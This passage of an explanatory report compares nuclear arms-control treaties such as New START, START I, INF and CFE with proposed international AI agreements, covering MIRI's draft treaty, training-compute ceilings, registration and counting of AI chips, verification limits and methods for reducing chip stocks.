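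Russian officials were more worried about what the weapons could carry after a breakout. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov put this at 1,286 warheads in the worst case, according to MPR News (2019). Eight warheads for each tube and 20 cruise missiles for each bomber give a similar figure:

56 × 8 + 41 × 20 = 1,268.

On those assumptions, almost two thirds of the danger came from the bombers, which the treaty would have counted as 41 warheads. Both governments accepted that undercount in 2010.

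Ryabkov raised the matter as an obstacle to extending the treaty, but Russia agreed to an extension two years later without winning permanent conversions. The complaint may therefore have been partly a bargaining position. It still exposed a weakness in rules that allow reversible conversions, which are only as reliable as the inspections that follow them.

### From extension to expiry

New START was due to run for ten years, and the parties could extend it by up to five. In 2019, officials in the first Trump administration objected that it did not cover Russia's new types of long-range weapon, its short-range nuclear weapons or any Chinese nuclear weapons. They sought a wider agreement and then a short extension, but got neither. President Joe Biden and President Putin extended the treaty for the full five years on 3 February 2021, two days before it would have expired. The extension kept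 the same ceilings and required no further cuts.

Inspections had already stopped in March 2020, when both countries suspended them because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and they never resumed. In January 2023 the United States found Russia in violation for refusing to let inspectors return, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) notes in an updated fact sheet. Putin announced in February that Russia was suspending its participation. Like the CFE Treaty, New START allowed withdrawal but had no clause on suspension.

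Russia said it would keep to the numerical limits but stopped supplying data. The United States responded by withholding its own data and notifications and barring Russian inspectors. The two sides could still count silos and submarines by satellite, but they could no longer check the number of warheads on a missile. START I's attribution rule would at least have let them estimate that number from the number of launchers.

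The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and its text allowed no second extension. Putin had offered to keep respecting the limits while the two sides negotiated. President Trump rejected the offer, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new kind of arms control that would include China.

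*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal under which both sides would do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. The deal, if it existed, produced no agreement. On 5 August, six months after the treaty expired, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the two countries had no dialogue on the subject (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

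Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), a Reuters report in The Korea Times, says they set no date for the dialogue and announced no arms control talks. The next day Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect formal negotiations with the United States, whether or not China joined, according to RT's *Рябков* (2026).

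China has consistently refused to join the United States and Russia in talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. A common ceiling like New START's would not solve that problem. A limit of 1,550 deployed warheads would require no cuts from China and leave it room to build, while a much lower limit would require far larger cuts from the United States and Russia than from China.

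Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, has proposed a freeze as a first step. The three countries, together with Britain and France, would stop enlarging their nuclear forces and promise not to add warheads to existing missiles and bombers. Satellites could help check the number of missiles and bombers, but verifying the promise about warheads would require new inspections.

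## What draft AI agreements would limit, and in what order

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a complete draft treaty on AI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, with definitions, deadlines and inspection rights. No government has adopted it. Its fifteen articles are meant to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until they can do so safely. The researchers think the halt might have to last for decades. They call their numerical limits best guesses and accept that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

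The draft caps the scale of training and places most AI chips under inspection, but it does not limit the number of chips.

### A ceiling on training

| Computation used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval by inspectors, approved methods only |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Ban |

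The ban would be a steep cut, applying as soon as the agreement entered into force, with no interim ceilings. A 100-day training run on 10,000 H100 chips would use 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 35 times the limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, roughly three times the limit.

By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were above the limit, and developers had released the weights of many of them. Since nobody can recall those files, the draft lets people keep using the models and limits only further training. The draft would ideally limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

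Chips can calculate with shorter or longer numbers and work faster with shorter ones, so the draft also includes a rule for counting operations. The rule counts the operations performed or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher. A developer therefore could not lower its total by switching number formats.

Before a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to disclose its code, its data and an estimate of the total computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and they would check that it used only methods on an approved list. The draft restricts methods partly because a fixed limit on computation allows more capable models as methods improve. For the same reason, it bans research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train.

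### Registering and gathering the chips

The draft measures hardware in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing speed of one H100 chip. Chips that are in one place, or linked by fast connections, form a "covered chip cluster" if they total more than 16 H100-equivalents or have more combined memory than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own a covered cluster.

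Under Article V, each state would have 120 days from entry into force to find every covered cluster on its territory, register the chips and gather them at declared sites that inspectors can visit. Large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data centre, but would still own them and could use them remotely. States would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and could not break up a cluster to avoid having it counted.

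Inspectors would check that the chips at the declared sites were running existing models or doing other permitted work. If the inspectors could not tell, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

The draft treats broken and surplus chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction, much as the CFE Treaty counted a tank until its owner had finished destroying it. Owners could not destroy chips without supervision, because a state could then report a batch as scrapped and hide it. The draft leaves the method of destruction to an unwritten annex, so it has no equivalent of the arms treaties' detailed rules on where to cut a weapon apart.

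Inspectors could also visit undeclared sites, up to 20 times a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But every such visit would need a consensus of the agreement's Executive Council, which at first would consist only of the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, whereas a host under the INF Treaty could not refuse a visit to a listed site. To make up for blocked inspections, the draft relies on each country's intelligence services and on whistleblowers, to whom it promises asylum.

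### Why the largest clusters come first

Appendix D of the draft describes how states would carry out the registration in practice. It starts with the largest clusters because they could complete a banned training run fastest. The time a cluster needs is:

seconds = training limit in FLOP ÷ (number of H100-equivalents × FLOP per second achieved by each).

Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 is twice as fast as in 16-bit, and half of full speed. That comes to about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. For a cluster of 100:

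10²⁴ ÷ (100 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 10⁷ seconds, or 117 days.

The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
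| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | None |

For clusters of 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents, the deadline falls shortly before the cluster could reach the ban's threshold. Some clusters of sizes in between could reach it well before their deadlines. A cluster of 5,000 could finish a banned run in a little over two days, but its deadline is day 10. A cluster of 500 would need 23 days, and its deadline is day 100. Under the draft, governments are expected to start tracking clusters above 1,000 before the agreement takes effect, which would narrow the gap for the cluster of 5,000 but not for the cluster of 500.

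The largest clusters are also the easiest to find. Satellites can identify a data centre with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents by its size, electrical equipment and heat, but they are little help in finding a cluster of 100. Because most AI chips are in relatively few places, the first deadlines would cover most of them.

On day 1, officials and foreign inspectors would go to the biggest data centres to stop anyone from removing chips. Over the next nine days, they would trace smaller clusters through sales records and interviews with people who build and maintain data centres. They would also visit sites with unusually high electricity use, such as aluminium smelters, in case one concealed a data centre. By day 100, they would be moving chips out of sites with fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents, with inspectors accompanying every major transfer. After that, they would look for clusters of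 16 to 100 H100-equivalents.

This two-year timetable conflicts with Article V, which gives states 120 days to find and gather every covered cluster. But Appendix D requires all owners to report their clusters by day 100, so the two years may be meant for finding unreported clusters. Negotiators would have to choose one deadline, since a state could not otherwise tell when an unregistered cluster of 50 chips became a violation.

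The paper concedes that registering chips in stages could give states more opportunities to hide them and set up secret data centres. The Soviet Union had to finish moving its equipment beyond the Urals before it signed the CFE Treaty, whereas an owner of small clusters would have until well after the AI agreement took effect to hide chips. The draft forbids such concealment, but inspectors would lack the complete baseline needed to prove it.

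### No ceiling on the number of chips

The draft has every part of a reduction schedule for chips except dated ceilings, although it leaves much of the detail to annexes. Factories could keep making chips if inspectors tracked each one from production to a declared site. The Executive Council could limit annual production, but the limit is meant to allow replacements and "modest expansion", so the world's stock could still grow.

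A state would have to give up working chips only in unusual cases. The council could take hardware from a state that broke the rules. A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, within that time, hand over or permanently disable its covered clusters and chipmaking equipment. None of the four arms treaties required this of a departing party. A government that leaves because it believes its supreme interests are in danger seems unlikely to give up this hardware first. The draft backs the requirement with the threat of sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes.

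Scher and colleagues considered having states destroy their existing chips. They estimate that if states also shut down the chip factories, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give the others plenty of time to respond. A country that still had its chips could rebuild its AI capabilities much faster. Scher and colleagues still chose to let states keep the chips, because people could go on using today's AI services and because the researchers think inspectors can detect forbidden training. Anyone who doubts that inspectors can do this has more reason to favor a drawdown of hardware.

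### What the draft takes from arms treaties

The paper cites precedents for most articles of its draft agreement, with the caveat that a precedent shows only that states can agree to a measure, not that it would work for AI. For a numerical limit, it cites the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. For limits below existing levels, it cites START I and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the main naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

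They also cite START I for its exchange of site diagrams and coordinates, the INF Treaty for its monitoring of missile plants, and the Chemical Weapons Convention for its inspections of suspected sites. As a precedent for staged registration, they cite the 1963 test ban, which left out underground tests because these were hard to detect.

The draft has no interim ceilings like those in START I and no schedule for eliminating set shares of an excess like the one in the CFE Treaty, probably because it has no chip reductions to phase in.

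### Other plans for limiting computation

According to Scher and colleagues, Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) and *Toward a global regime for compute governance* (2025), by Ananthi Al Ramiah and others, also aim to prevent superintelligence until the world is ready for it. Plans for controlling AI chips differ in how they treat chips that companies have already bought. Some would not try to locate them. Leaving them untracked is easier, and newly made chips will soon far outnumber them.

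Scher and colleagues object that the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, not on their share of the total. They calculate that a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could complete a banned training run in 12 days, however many new chips inspectors were tracking elsewhere. They also reject voluntary registration, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

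Another option is to build monitoring devices into the chips, so that owners would not have to move them. The paper favours this in the long run but estimates that devices secure enough for rival states to trust would take two to five years to develop. Until then, it says, the only alternative to gathering the chips is to destroy them.

### Objections to the draft

Under the draft, governments would give up the benefits of more capable AI indefinitely, and the United States would give up its lead. The justification is the risk of extinction, which, according to the draft, many experts put at around 10 percent. Someone who thinks the risk is far smaller has little reason to accept these losses, and most of the arguments over details depend on this disagreement about the size of the risk.

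Scher and colleagues argue that governments should not wait for clearer signs of danger, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous and because waiting would make an agreement harder to enforce. If developers had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe or do much of the work of AI research, inspectors would have to control how people used it as well as what they trained. By then, chips would also have spread to more places. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously pose this problem. AI has advanced a long way since then, so an agreement made today might need the stricter controls.

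The authors doubt that a pause of a few years would be enough, even if AI systems were used to work out how to make more powerful systems safe. They argue that early systems may not be capable enough to do this, and that systems capable enough may not be trustworthy. They concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they want an agreement that can last longer if necessary.

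The draft would also give governments a register of chips and the power to monitor researchers, which an authoritarian state could abuse. The paper responds that without an agreement, as few as one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, and that safeguards could limit the new powers. This comparison of dangers is persuasive only if superintelligence is near and its owners could control it, but the paper also expresses doubt that anyone could.

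### Six political stages

Appendix C describes how the United States and China might reach the full agreement. The authors call it a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation, and give no dates.

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | A joint declaration on responsible AI, a promise not to be first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and early tracking of chips |
| 2 | Secure communication channels, yearly confidential reports on important AI systems and data centres, and advance notice of large training runs |
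| 3 | Negotiations on the limits, and tests of ways to verify how chips are used |
| 4 | The agreement takes effect |
| 5 | Research on making superintelligence safe and on its social effects |
| 6 | Superintelligence, with the safeguards developed in stage 5 |

The AI plan would set binding limits only in its fourth stage. Chip registration, from day 1 to year 2, would also take place in that stage, although governments would have begun tracking chips earlier. The first two stages resemble the data exchanges and inspections that the United States and the Soviet Union began before START I took effect. Those countries had already signed a treaty with numerical limits, however, whereas a government that entered stage 1 of the AI plan would not be committing itself to stage 4.

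### American and Chinese talks in 2026

The United States and China have taken some of the early steps. They held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the American administration changed, as Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* recounts.

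Trump and Xi agreed to new government talks at a summit in May 2026. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, expected the first round to try to define basic terms such as "frontier model". The two sides discussed AI that September during trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

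Later that month, at the White House, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify a warning. Neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

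Ahead of the next summit, in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported his remarks and added that Trump had been reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

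According to Bessent, the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Lawder and Chiacu do not mention a session of the new dialogue, which was due to meet by November. The understanding on military decisions resembles the declaration in the first stage of the Scher scenario, and the warning channel belongs to the second stage. But the two countries have not announced joint tracking of chips, which the scenario also puts in its first stage and which every later limit depends on.

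In the week of the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. The draft agreement would let its members buy chips from one another, and purchases would normally be approved provided that inspectors tracked the chips. The United States would therefore have to relax controls that it has just tightened, though it could offer to do so in exchange for inspections in China.

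Trump told the other APEC leaders in Shenzhen that he would oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle AI (Castillo and Kurtenbach, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, 2026). He acknowledged that the technology had some bad elements that needed careful management (IANS, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026). Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Trump's objection to global rules would not prevent a deal between the two countries, but a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP is the kind of restriction he promised to resist. He and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they still have tariff cuts and a trade truce to settle.

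## Counting and reducing AI chips

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would have states register their AI chips, but it sets no ceiling on their number. A hardware drawdown would need a ceiling, along with a baseline, a rule for adding up different types of chips and a procedure for removing chips from the count. No inspector has yet counted chips under a treaty, so the evidence on how this would work comes from market estimates, verification research and worked examples.

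### Why chips could take the place of launchers

Chips are expensive physical objects. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, puts the price of an H100 at about $25,000, so 50,000 of them cost about $1.25 billion, a sum that is hard to leave out of a company's accounts.

Few firms can make AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the fast memory they use, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits.

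Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 72 percent of the capacity sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. An agreement between those two governments could therefore cover about four fifths of the capacity sold in that period.

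AI chips are harder to count by satellite than missile launchers. Satellites can show a large data centre but not how many chips are inside, just as they can show a silo but not the number of warheads on its missile. Inspectors would have to go in and count the chips, or a treaty could borrow START I's method and assume that each building holds as many chips as its power supply can run. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts, so a site with a 100-megawatt supply would count as 100,000. The estimate would need regular revision because newer chips do more work with the same power.

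Scher and Thiergart write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that inspectors could start counting chips immediately if governments let them in. The inspectors would install cameras to check that no declared chip left its building. Later, chips might report their location by exchanging signals with servers at known places, though the chips' security would have to improve first.

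### Adding up unlike chips

If a treaty counted every chip equally, owners would gain computing power by replacing old chips with stronger ones, much as limits on launchers left room for more warheads on each missile. This could happen quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more of Google's TPU chips in its third fiscal quarter of 2026 than in its second, and the total computing power of those shipments doubled.

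H100-equivalents avoid this problem by counting computing speed:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second for that type ÷ 1,979 trillion.

The divisor is the H100's speed, taken from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Epoch AI explains in *AI Chip Sales*, its database of chips sold by the largest designers, that it chose 8-bit arithmetic because companies now use it widely to train and run models. The ratings below follow from Epoch AI's figures.

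| Chip | Designer | H100-equivalents per chip | Chips that make up 1,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | NVIDIA | 0.15 | 6,690 |
| A100 | NVIDIA | 0.32 | 3,170 |
| Ascend 910B | Huawei | 0.35 | 2,830 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 0.67 | 1,480 |
| H100 or H200 | NVIDIA | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| MI300X | AMD | 1.3 | 760 |
| TPUv7 | Google | 2.3 | 430 |

If a treaty gives each type of chip a fixed rating, inspectors only have to identify the type and count the chips, as with the warheads START I attributed to each type of missile. But the owner can gain by choosing chips that do more than their rating suggests, as START I's parties could by putting weapons on bombers, which could carry more than the treaty counted.

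The largest omission in a count of H100-equivalents is memory. A chip must read the model's weights from memory to produce each word of an answer, so inference speed often depends more on memory than on arithmetic. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and reads 3.35 terabytes a second, while an H200 has 141 gigabytes and reads 4.8, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. Both count as one H100-equivalent, but the H200 can run a mid-sized model up to 1.9 times as fast, according to the investment firm Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*. A server with eight H200s can also hold a very large model that does not fit on eight H100s.

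The rating leaves out the speed of the links between chips as well. NVIDIA's H800, a version of the H100 designed for China with slower links, also counts as one H100. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, so slow links can leave them idle.

Number format usually matters less, because most chips speed up in the same proportion when they work with shorter numbers. One exception is NVIDIA's B200, which SemiAnalysis lists at 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, about 4.5 times the H100's 8-bit speed. A rule that measures chips by their 8-bit speed does not count the extra 4-bit speed, even if the owner runs models in 4-bit arithmetic.

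Together, these omissions have a large effect. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit operations had grown only 2.6-fold. Capacity to run agents per H100-equivalent therefore rose by about 77 percent. A state that could replace its chips at the same pace could cut its H100-equivalents by 43 percent in a year and still run as many agents.

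A second ceiling, on memory, would help. START I limited throw-weight as well as warheads, and the draft agreement already uses both speed and memory to decide which clusters to register. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) instead combines speed, memory and links in a single index. This is closer to what chips can do, but negotiators would have to agree on how to weight each part, and each government would favour the formula that gave its own chips a low rating.

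### What is known about the baseline

In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's data to estimate the world's stock of AI chips at 20.2 million. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of them, or 78 percent, to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies or to owners it could not identify. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for.

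Epoch had identified the sites of only about 15 percent of the stock, or roughly 3 million chips. It had limited its search to large data centres that it could confirm from public sources such as permits and satellite photographs. Treaty inspectors with access to company records would locate many more.

Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 20.2 million chips may be a count of H100-equivalents. It is close to Epoch AI's estimate that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running. Confusing the two units would give a treaty the wrong baseline, since an H20 is one chip but only 0.15 of an H100-equivalent.

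These chip counts are estimates. For NVIDIA, the largest designer, Epoch AI divides the company's reported revenue among its chip models and uses estimated prices to work out how many it sold. Most of Epoch AI's estimates for individual chips and periods could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. They also include chips that owners have retired. If a state declared fewer chips than its companies had bought, inspectors could not tell from sales figures whether the missing ones were broken, resold or hidden.

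The CFE parties argued over a few thousand weapons in their baseline. A 1 percent error in a stock of 20.2 million chips would be about 200,000 chips.

### Where detection fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: monitoring chips at declared sites, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding undeclared sites. They conclude that the search for undeclared sites would fail first as better training methods reduce the number of chips needed for a violation.

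Part of the evidence is a computer program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, and missed all four smaller ones. Looking for smaller data centres also means checking more places. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough for about 100 H100s.

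The 10,000 figure depends on one analysis of public images. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also warn that a determined state might hide a site with 10,000 chips or more, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

Existing proposals set limits both above and below this line. Assuming an H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, Anthony Aguirre's plan would ban clusters faster than about 100,000 H100s, and a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues would ban those faster than about 10,000. Satellites could help enforce both bans, but not the plans' licensing rules, which would start at about 1,000 H100s in Aguirre's plan and 100 in the other. They also couldn't help enforce the draft agreement's requirement to register clusters above 16 H100s.

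Scher and Thiergart would concentrate on tracking chips rather than searching for buildings. They expect developers to be increasingly able to spread one training run over many data centres, so that even sites with about 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run. A treaty that exempted small sites would then miss some of the chips that could be used in such a run.

### How undeclared chips matter more as stocks fall

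Suppose a state declares 1,000,000 chips, all of the same type, and fails to declare another 50,000. It then reduces its declared stock on schedule but keeps the undeclared chips.

| Declared chips | Undeclared chips as a share of declared | Largest undeclared stock within a 5 percent tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 5% | 50,000 |
| 500,000 | 10% | 25,000 |
| 200,000 | 25% | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 50% | 5,000 |

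An honest rival with 1,000,000 chips starts only slightly behind the cheat, but ends with 100,000 chips to the cheat's 150,000. The cheat reports a 90 percent cut but has reduced its real stock by about 86 percent, and that small difference leaves it with 50 percent more chips than its rival.

The last column shows how much better inspectors must get at finding hidden chips. If the two states accept a hidden advantage of 5 percent, inspectors must be able to find any hidden stock larger than 50,000 chips at first and larger than 5,000 by the end. At 200,000 declared chips, the tolerance is 10,000, which is about the number of chips at the smallest single site that public satellite analysis can reliably find. Below that, the parties would have to rely on chip records and inspections of smaller sites, or accept a larger possible advantage.

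For a ban on large training runs, the share of chips that are hidden matters less. Scher and colleagues set a limit of 10²⁴ operations per run. At the speed they assume, 50,000 hidden H100s could reach that limit in under six hours, whether or not the declared stock had fallen. A treaty meant to stop such runs would therefore need strict checks from the first day, while one meant to keep two rivals evenly matched could tighten its checks as the ceilings came down.

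Even then, inspectors would need to start searching early. Any chips hidden at the start would have come from earlier sales, and the records and the memories of the people who installed them would be freshest in the first months. The parties could also schedule the lowest ceilings for later, when more of the hidden chips would have worn out. Epoch AI estimates that a chip likely lasts three to six years. If inspectors tracked all new chips, a cheating party could not easily replace hidden ones that failed, so its hidden stock would probably shrink over several years.

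### A baseline that keeps moving

Both superpowers' nuclear forces were already shrinking when START I took effect, whereas the stock of AI chips is growing fast. The computing capacity the industry adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI. That is down from roughly sixfold in 2023, and growth may have slowed further since, though the evidence is not statistically significant. If cumulative sales kept growing at the 2.6-fold rate Epoch measured over the past year, they would rise from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to about 50 million at the end of 2026.

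At this rate of growth, a percentage cut means little without a date. Suppose a state holds 1,000,000 H100-equivalents on the baseline date, its stock grows 2.5-fold a year, and negotiators agree to a 50% cut.

| Time since the baseline date | Holdings without a treaty | Cut needed to reach half the baseline | Half of current holdings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 50% | 500,000 |
| 1 year | 2,500,000 | 80% | 1,250,000 |
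| 2 years | 6,250,000 | 92% | 3,125,000 |

If a state's stock of AI chips grew 2.5-fold a year, then after two years, cutting it to half the baseline would mean giving up 92 percent of the chips in use. A government that instead halved its current holdings could honestly announce a 50 percent cut while keeping more than three times as many chips as it had on the baseline date. START I took forty months to enter into force, and over that period the same growth would make the stock about 21 times as large.

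Talks could make chip stocks grow faster. If each state had to halve the stock it held on a future counting date, every two chips it bought before then would let it keep one more afterwards. Both sides would therefore have a reason to buy as many as they could. This is a prediction, since governments have not yet negotiated over chip numbers, but the incentive follows from how the cut is calculated.

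A rule like the CFE Treaty's would weaken the incentive to buy extra chips but not remove it. The treaty required states to remove 25% of their excess by the first deadline, 60% by the second and all of it by the third. On that schedule, a state that bought 100 extra chips could still hold 75 of them at the first deadline, 40 at the second and none at the third. A state that wanted to train a powerful model before the last deadline might still think the purchase worthwhile.

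Common ceilings fixed in advance would give a state no extra allowance for building up, though it might still do so to gain bargaining power while the ceilings were under discussion. Negotiators could instead choose a baseline date before the talks began, but inspectors could not count past holdings directly and would have to reconstruct them from sales records. A past date would also tend to preserve the lead of whichever state was ahead at the time, and China would have little reason to accept one that fixed the present American advantage of about seven to one.

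An early halt to deliveries of new AI chips, like the INF Treaty's immediate ban on missile production, would do the most to keep the baseline stable, and the small number of suppliers makes it possible. But buyers would have to accept the halt before they knew the final ceilings, and chips already on order would need a separate rule. If the parties allowed replacements, an owner would have to remove 2.3 H100s or about seven A100s for each new TPUv7.

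### Taking chips off the count

Destruction is the hardest method to reverse. The draft agreement does not specify a procedure for it. Any procedure would have to prevent the owner from repairing or reusing the processor and its memory, as the INF rules prevented crews from reassembling missiles. Owners would probably destroy their oldest chips first, because these use the most power per computation. An owner could remove 1,000 H100-equivalents by scrapping about 3,170 A100s and keep all its newer hardware.

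Companies would bear most of the cost of scrapping chips. A million H100s at $25,000 each cost $25 billion, and governments would have to decide whether to compensate the owners. Belarus stopped scrapping tanks because it could not afford the work, but with chips, most of the cost would be the lost value of the hardware.

Factory monitoring would keep owners from buying replacements. In Koopmanschap and Barten's system, inspectors would track each new chip from manufacture through testing and packaging to installation at a monitored site. They would halt production at any factory they could not track. American inspectors at the Votkinsk missile plant had to watch one gate, but chip inspectors would have to watch several kinds of plant in several countries. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would have to cooperate in an agreement negotiated by the United States and China, and China would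 have to open its own chip plants to inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for leading AI chips today, though this could change if older, simpler chips were enough to violate the agreement.

If factories stopped making AI chips, the stock would eventually shrink even if no one destroyed any. Little would disappear at first, because chips last three to six years and, in a stock that has been growing 2.5-fold a year, about 60 percent of the capacity is less than a year old. The decline might take longer than those lifespans suggest, because companies retire many working chips to replace them with better ones, and under a halt they would have no better ones to buy.

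Verified power-off is faster and cheaper. Inspectors would check that an owner had switched its chips off and then monitor the site continuously. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this reliable because an operator can cut the power to a whole data centre from one point. But the owner can turn the power back on, so a state with 400,000 chips running and 600,000 switched off could run all one million soon after it expelled the inspectors.

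An AI treaty could set one limit on all chips and another on those in use, as New START did with launchers. It could also require owners to turn chips off as a first step, much as the INF Treaty had missiles moved early to elimination sites. Chips could be off within weeks, while inspectors prepared for their destruction. Inspectors would know from factory records which chips should be in a powered-down building, and tracking new deliveries would keep the owner from buying others to run elsewhere.

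The last method is to confine chips to permitted uses, such as running existing models. Scher and Thiergart suggest doing this by slowing the links between groups of chips. In their example, each group of 128 chips keeps fast internal links but has only a slow connection to the outside. This connection is fast enough to send out answers as text, but too slow for the constant exchange of updates in a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the cables and switches but not to the company's code. Scher and Thiergart think this would require only minor changes to existing technology, whereas most of the other verification methods they review need years of development.

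Confinement would probably meet the least resistance from companies, because owners could still earn money from the chips. It is also the weakest reduction, because the chips could run as many copies of existing models as before and their owner could restore the fast links if the agreement collapsed. Factories could make confinement more durable by building chips suited only to inference or by adding devices that monitor what a chip does and resist tampering. Scher and Thiergart estimate that developers could design and test one such device in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

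Whether a confined chip should still be counted depends on what the treaty limits. If the treaty limits hardware for training, the chip could count as zero as long as inspectors kept checking the links. If it limits total computing capacity, the chip would still count in full, because its owner could use it for any AI work other than large-scale training.

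## Lowering ceilings on training compute

A treaty could limit how much computation a developer uses in any one training run, without restricting chips. The limit could fall on set dates, for example from 10²⁶ FLOP on the first day to 10²⁵ after two years and 10²⁴ after four. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues starts at 10²⁴ and sets no dates for further cuts.

A falling ceiling on training compute is easier to introduce than a cut in chips, because states do not have to declare a baseline or destroy anything. It would not apply to finished runs, so a developer that completed a run of 10²⁶ FLOP before the limit fell could keep the model and run as many copies as its chips allowed. Developers would know when each cut was coming and would probably hurry to finish their biggest runs before it. The treaty would also need a rule for runs in progress. If the ceiling on the day a run ended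 applied to the whole run, developers could not gain by starting an enormous one just before a cut.

### A limit on tests instead of weapons

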